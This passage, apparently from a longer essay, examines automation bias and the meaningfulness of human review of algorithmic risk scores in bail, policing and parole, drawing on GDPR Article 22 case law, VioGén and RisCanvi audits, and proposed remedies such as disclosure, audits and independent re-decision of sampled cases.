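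Skill does not fully protect anyone against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones rated about 20% correctly and the very experienced ones fewer than half. Judges weigh arguments rather than images, but these radiologists had the expertise that defenders of human review rely on, and they could see the evidence against a wrong suggestion in the scan itself.

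The tendency to defer too easily may not be specific to machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. A judge who defers too easily to a score might therefore defer just as easily to a probation officer's opinion.

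A requirement that looks like good practice can penalize officials for departing from a program's result. Martínez Cristóbal writes that VioGén requires officers who disagree with the program to write an additional report justifying their disagreement. Courts want officials and judges to explain themselves, so the report itself is hard to object to. But agreeing requires no explanation, so it is always the easiest decision for an officer at the end of a shift. China's FaXin system reportedly sends an alert when a judge departs from its recommendation, which creates an even stronger incentive to agree.

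A judge who never departs from the software's draft may still have meaningful discretion. If the software drafts a travel ban based on two facts and both are correct, she has nothing to correct. Whether her discretion is meaningful depends on whether she would notice a false fact, and a court can find that out only by testing her on files where someone already knows which facts are true.

### What "solely automated" means

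In February 2018 the EU countries' data protection authorities adopted guidelines on when a decision counts as "solely" automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. A review is not enough if it is a "token gesture", or if the reviewer routinely applies a computer's profiles without any actual influence on the result.

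Under these guidelines, a judge's involvement depends on whether she reads the files, not on how often she departs from the score. A judge who reads every file is still involved even if she follows the score 98 times in 100. Whether she reads them can be hard to prove. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes how the Amsterdam Court of Appeal handled a similar problem in April 2023, when drivers challenged Uber for deactivating their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, and the company had a risk team in Kraków. The court noted that the messages to drivers were very general and named no specific conduct, and it found that the human role was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". A court could apply similar reasoning to a judge whose orders would fit any defendant.

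The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, went further in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

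The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision. A poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so it played a "determining role". The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The agency wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

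Applied to judges, this reasoning would depend more on how judges generally respond to scores than on what an individual judge does. Suppose a company supplies Daniel's score, and the judges of his court detain nearly everyone who scores 4 or more. The company would then be making an automated decision about him even if his own judge spent an hour on the file. Its scoring would be unlawful unless a law authorised it and provided safeguards, including a right to human intervention. The relevant figure would be the share of high-scoring people whom the judges detain, which can be close to 100% even if judges often depart from low scores. The ruling does not specify what percentage is enough.

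It is uncertain whether the SCHUFA ruling applies to courts. Bail decisions fall under the Law Enforcement Directive, whose similar wording the Court of Justice did not interpret in this case. The Court of Justice was also concerned about one institution holding the formula while another makes the decision, which would not happen if a court ran its own scoring tool. And a judge, unlike a bank, must hear the parties and usually give reasons, which would make it harder to show that the score had determined the result.

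AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Alejandro Huergo, a Spanish law professor, as saying that Article 22 "has a big hole for these cases", since RisCanvi's rating influences prison officials without binding them. He said this before the SCHUFA ruling, which narrowed the hole but did not clearly close it for prisons and criminal courts.

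In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. A judge who nearly always follows a risk score would struggle to show meaningful involvement. But the test matters less than in the EU, because the Act replaced the general ban with a list of safeguards. Unless a decision uses sensitive data such as health records, an organisation may automate it completely, provided it informs the people affected and lets them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. British data protection law binds courts too, but as in the EU, the regulator can't supervise their judicial work.

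### What a departure rate can show

In Catalonia, about 100 prison professionals act as "validators", who decide whether RisCanvi's rating fits the facts their colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' conclusion matched the program's in "95% of cases, if not more". Spanish police accept VioGén's scores about as often. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the VioGén figure to a 2014 study, and The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials gave a similar figure a decade later.

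A departure rate of about 5% suggests, but can't alone establish, that people are approving whatever the computer produces. Eticas draws this conclusion about VioGén, arguing that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation. They may well do so, but the rate could also be low partly because most scores give no cause for alarm. In 2021, about 87% of VioGén's active cases were in the two lowest levels. If a bail tool recommends detaining 50 of 1,000 defendants and the judge releases all 1,000, her departure rate is only 5%, even though she has ignored every warning the tool gave.

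The rate also doesn't show whether the departures were right. Suppose a tool makes a yes-or-no recommendation in each of 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100, and a judge departs from it in 50 of the 1,000.

| The judge's 50 departures | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fall on the tool's mistakes | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Half fall on its mistakes | 25 | 25 | 100 |
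| 15 fall on its mistakes | 15 | 35 | 120 |
| They fall at random | 5 | 45 | 140 |

The total number of errors is the tool's 100, minus those the judge corrects, plus those she adds. Random departures correct only five errors because the tool is wrong in a tenth of all cases. To improve on the tool, the judge must be right more than half the time when she departs from it.

The judge who corrects 15 mistakes finds them three times as often as she would by chance, so she evidently knows something that the tool's forecasts don't reflect. But she trusts that knowledge too much and makes 20 more errors than if she had followed the tool every time.

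The table gives every error the same weight, though errors are seldom equally bad. If leaving a woman in danger is ten times worse than protecting one who is safe, an officer can raise the risk level needlessly ten times for each real danger he catches without doing more harm than good. An officer who makes many errors may therefore still be acting sensibly if most of them do little harm.

Real tools rarely come with the numbers needed to fill in such a table. About 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, later reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, the program had put 55 of the victims (56%) in one of these two levels. About 87% of all active cases in 2021 were in these levels, so a low score seemed to mean less danger, though far from none. The figures don't show how often an officer had raised the level in these cases, or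 how many women at higher levels are alive because of the police protection that came with the score.

RisCanvi's errors are better documented. An audit published in 2024 found that its full assessment missed about 72% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently, and its shorter screening about 84%, according to Martínez Cristóbal. Desmarais (2024), in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds*, also reported on its poor reliability. Validators who match such a program in 95% of cases could still correct many of its errors. For example, if 40 of 1,000 prisoners would reoffend violently and the program missed 29 of them, validators could catch all 29 by departing from it in less than 3% of cases. The match rate doesn't show whether they caught any.

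Many prisoners had no current rating for a judge to depart from. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid risk assessment at the time. The Catalan government planned to update RisCanvi in 2025, so the old match rate may no longer hold.

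### Pressure and blame

In his 2021 talk, which argued for the term "decisional forecast", Contini also explains why judges may not use the powers they have. The more cases a judge has, the harder it is for her to resist a forecast. He considers courts particularly vulnerable because judges are supposed to be free from undue influence. Rules of evidence and professional ethics control what may influence a judge, but a forecast can reach her without being checked under either. A system designed to help her is also designed to influence her, and Contini asks whether courts are "building a new channel for undue influences".

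He also describes an "accountability transfer", in which the people who use a machine's output become accountable for it. When an older kind of court software fails, an investigator should be able to tell whether the mistake came from a person or the program, but a judge who relies on a forecast may have to answer for an error whose cause nobody can trace.

Defenders of these tools can reply that courts were overloaded long before they had forecasts, and that software could relieve the pressure if managers don't assign more cases. Transferring accountability to the judge is not wrong in itself, because she must answer for her ruling under the argument from responsibility. It becomes unfair when she had no say in choosing the tool, can't inspect it and has ten minutes for each file.

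Martínez Cristóbal argues that officials also have an incentive to follow the program, because they can point to the protocol if it is wrong but are solely responsible if they depart from it and make a mistake. He calls the outcome "defensive" administration and concludes that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice. He relies mainly on legal and sociological theory, and his claim that workers accept between 70% and 90% of recommendations comes from a technology vendor. But the incentive he describes is plausible, and it fits the American finding that, just before an election, judges are more likely to follow recommendations to detain.

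In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies that call for human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad recommendations, reject good ones and seldom recognise which is which. He argues that requiring oversight can then do harm, because it reassures the public about a tool that an agency should never have bought and shifts the blame for failures from the people who bought it to the officials who have to use it.

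Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that using an algorithm for the decision is appropriate at all and that there is evidence the planned oversight works. The public could then review that justification. He does not conclude that governments should remove the human and let the software decide.

One reply is that a weak check is better than none. This is true if the tool will be adopted anyway, but Green argues that the promise of a human check often helps to get it approved. Another reply is that some people do use scores well. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people predicted whether released prisoners would return to prison, with help from a machine learning version of RisCanvi. The program made all groups slightly more accurate, and professionals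 generally did best. But nobody's freedom depended on the participants' answers, and a tool can help people on average even if they still miss its worst mistakes.

The most serious objection to Green is that the burden of proof falls only on tools, since no court has to show that its judges decide well without them. If agencies must prove that every tool works with its human overseers, they may keep a worse existing procedure simply because it needs no approval. Green's demand is reasonable for detention, where mistakes are grave and hard to see, but a court should have to provide the same kind of evidence about its current practice.

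### Human decisions with little deliberation

A human decision may involve little deliberation, even when no risk score or forecast is used. In England's single justice procedure, for example, one magistrate sitting with a legal adviser decides minor cases on paper. The procedure accounted for 57% of all cases that reached the magistrates' courts in the first quarter of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Statistics in development* (2025).

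Defendants have 21 days to respond to the charge. Around 24% plead guilty, 2% plead not guilty and get a hearing in an ordinary court, and 74% don't enter a plea, in which case the magistrate typically convicts them in their absence. New Law Journal reports that, according to the charity Transform Justice, many people don't know about the charge until after their conviction. They can have the case reopened by declaring that they were unaware of the charge.

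The magistrate can depart from what the prosecutor wants, and no software penalises her for it, but she usually lacks information. In three cases out of four she has heard nothing from the defendant, so she has little besides the prosecutor's evidence. Her position is much like that of a judge who sees only a score, except that someone with an interest in the result prepared the papers.

Her presence did not prevent a very large mistake. Between 2018 and 2023, train companies used the procedure in about 60,000 cases for fare offences that the law did not allow them to prosecute this way. In August 2024 the Chief Magistrate decided that these cases were invalid and that defendants should get back what they had paid. Anyone could have found the error by comparing the offence on the charge with the list of offences that the procedure covers, which requires no sympathy or practical wisdom.

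This weakens the argument that having many human judges keeps a country from repeating one flaw in every case. Judges prevent that only if they check for the flaw, and here court after court missed an error in the prosecutors' practice. A simple program like the one that checks German payment applications could have rejected all 60,000 cases on the day they arrived, provided that its programmer had the list right.

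The comparison does not justify replacing the magistrate, because a person who replies to the charge may describe an emergency that is not on any list, and somebody has to be able to recognise it. But automating the unanswered cases would remove far less deliberation than the word "magistrate" suggests. The stronger objection would be that the existing procedure already convicts people who have never had a chance to speak.

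### Remedies

Courts could require a judge to write down a provisional decision before seeing the score. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They followed bad advice less often than people who were given a suggestion with an explanation, but they liked these versions least. Portela and colleagues also had participants predict before seeing the program's estimate. Their results show that people can still benefit from a score after forming a view, although the study didn't test whether that order is better.

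Deciding before seeing the tool's score is most useful when the judge has important information that the tool lacks, as in Daniel's case. It has a drawback when the judge is worse than the tool, because she may become attached to her mistake. She can also easily look at the score first unless the software withholds it until she has entered her decision.

Another remedy is to require judges to give reasons for following a recommendation as well as for rejecting it, so that agreeing is no longer less work. The best evidence for this is indirect. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not help. A court that measures its judges mainly by how many cases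 they close should therefore not expect much from this rule. Judges can also satisfy it with a stock phrase or a paragraph from a language model, so the reasons would have to mention something specific to the case.

Disclosing a score to the parties lets the people with the most to lose check it. They must receive the score and the facts behind it before the ruling, while the judge can still change her mind. In the Basque Country, the police risk assessment goes into the report that judges receive as evidence, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*. A defence lawyer can dispute evidence in a report, but not a number that only the judge sees. Disclosure let Thor Jepsen expose the error in his score in Wisconsin, though this did not change his sentence.

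Audits can find faults that no single litigant could prove. RisCanvi had been in use for eleven years without an external audit when AlgorithmWatch wrote about it. The 2024 audit found errors that nobody could have seen from one prisoner's file. What an audit can establish depends heavily on the auditor's access to the system. The Spanish interior ministry did not take up Eticas' offer of a free confidential audit of VioGén, so Eticas worked from public records and interviews and acknowledged that its findings could not be conclusive.

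Public scrutiny may still have had some effect on VioGén. In January 2025, after a New York Times investigation, the government announced a new version that can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk. Officials said they had planned the changes long before, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the new protocol took effect on 30 June 2025 and includes alerts to judges and prosecutors about especially dangerous cases. A better program doesn't make officers more willing to question it, so an audit should also test the people who use it. Airport security services test their screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A court could give its judges practice files with a wrong score and count how many notice.

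Most laws rely on appeal as the remedy, and it can correct a decision about a particular person. It works best when the second judge reconsiders the facts without seeing the score. If she asks only whether the first judge was allowed to consider the score, as in *Loomis*, she may uphold a sentence without finding out whether the score was right. Appeal also comes too late to spare Daniel his days in jail, and it doesn't help people who never appeal. Most defendants in the single justice procedure don't answer the charge at all. To reach people like them, a court could have a second judge decide a random sample of closed cases from the original files, with the scores removed, and reopen any she decides differently.
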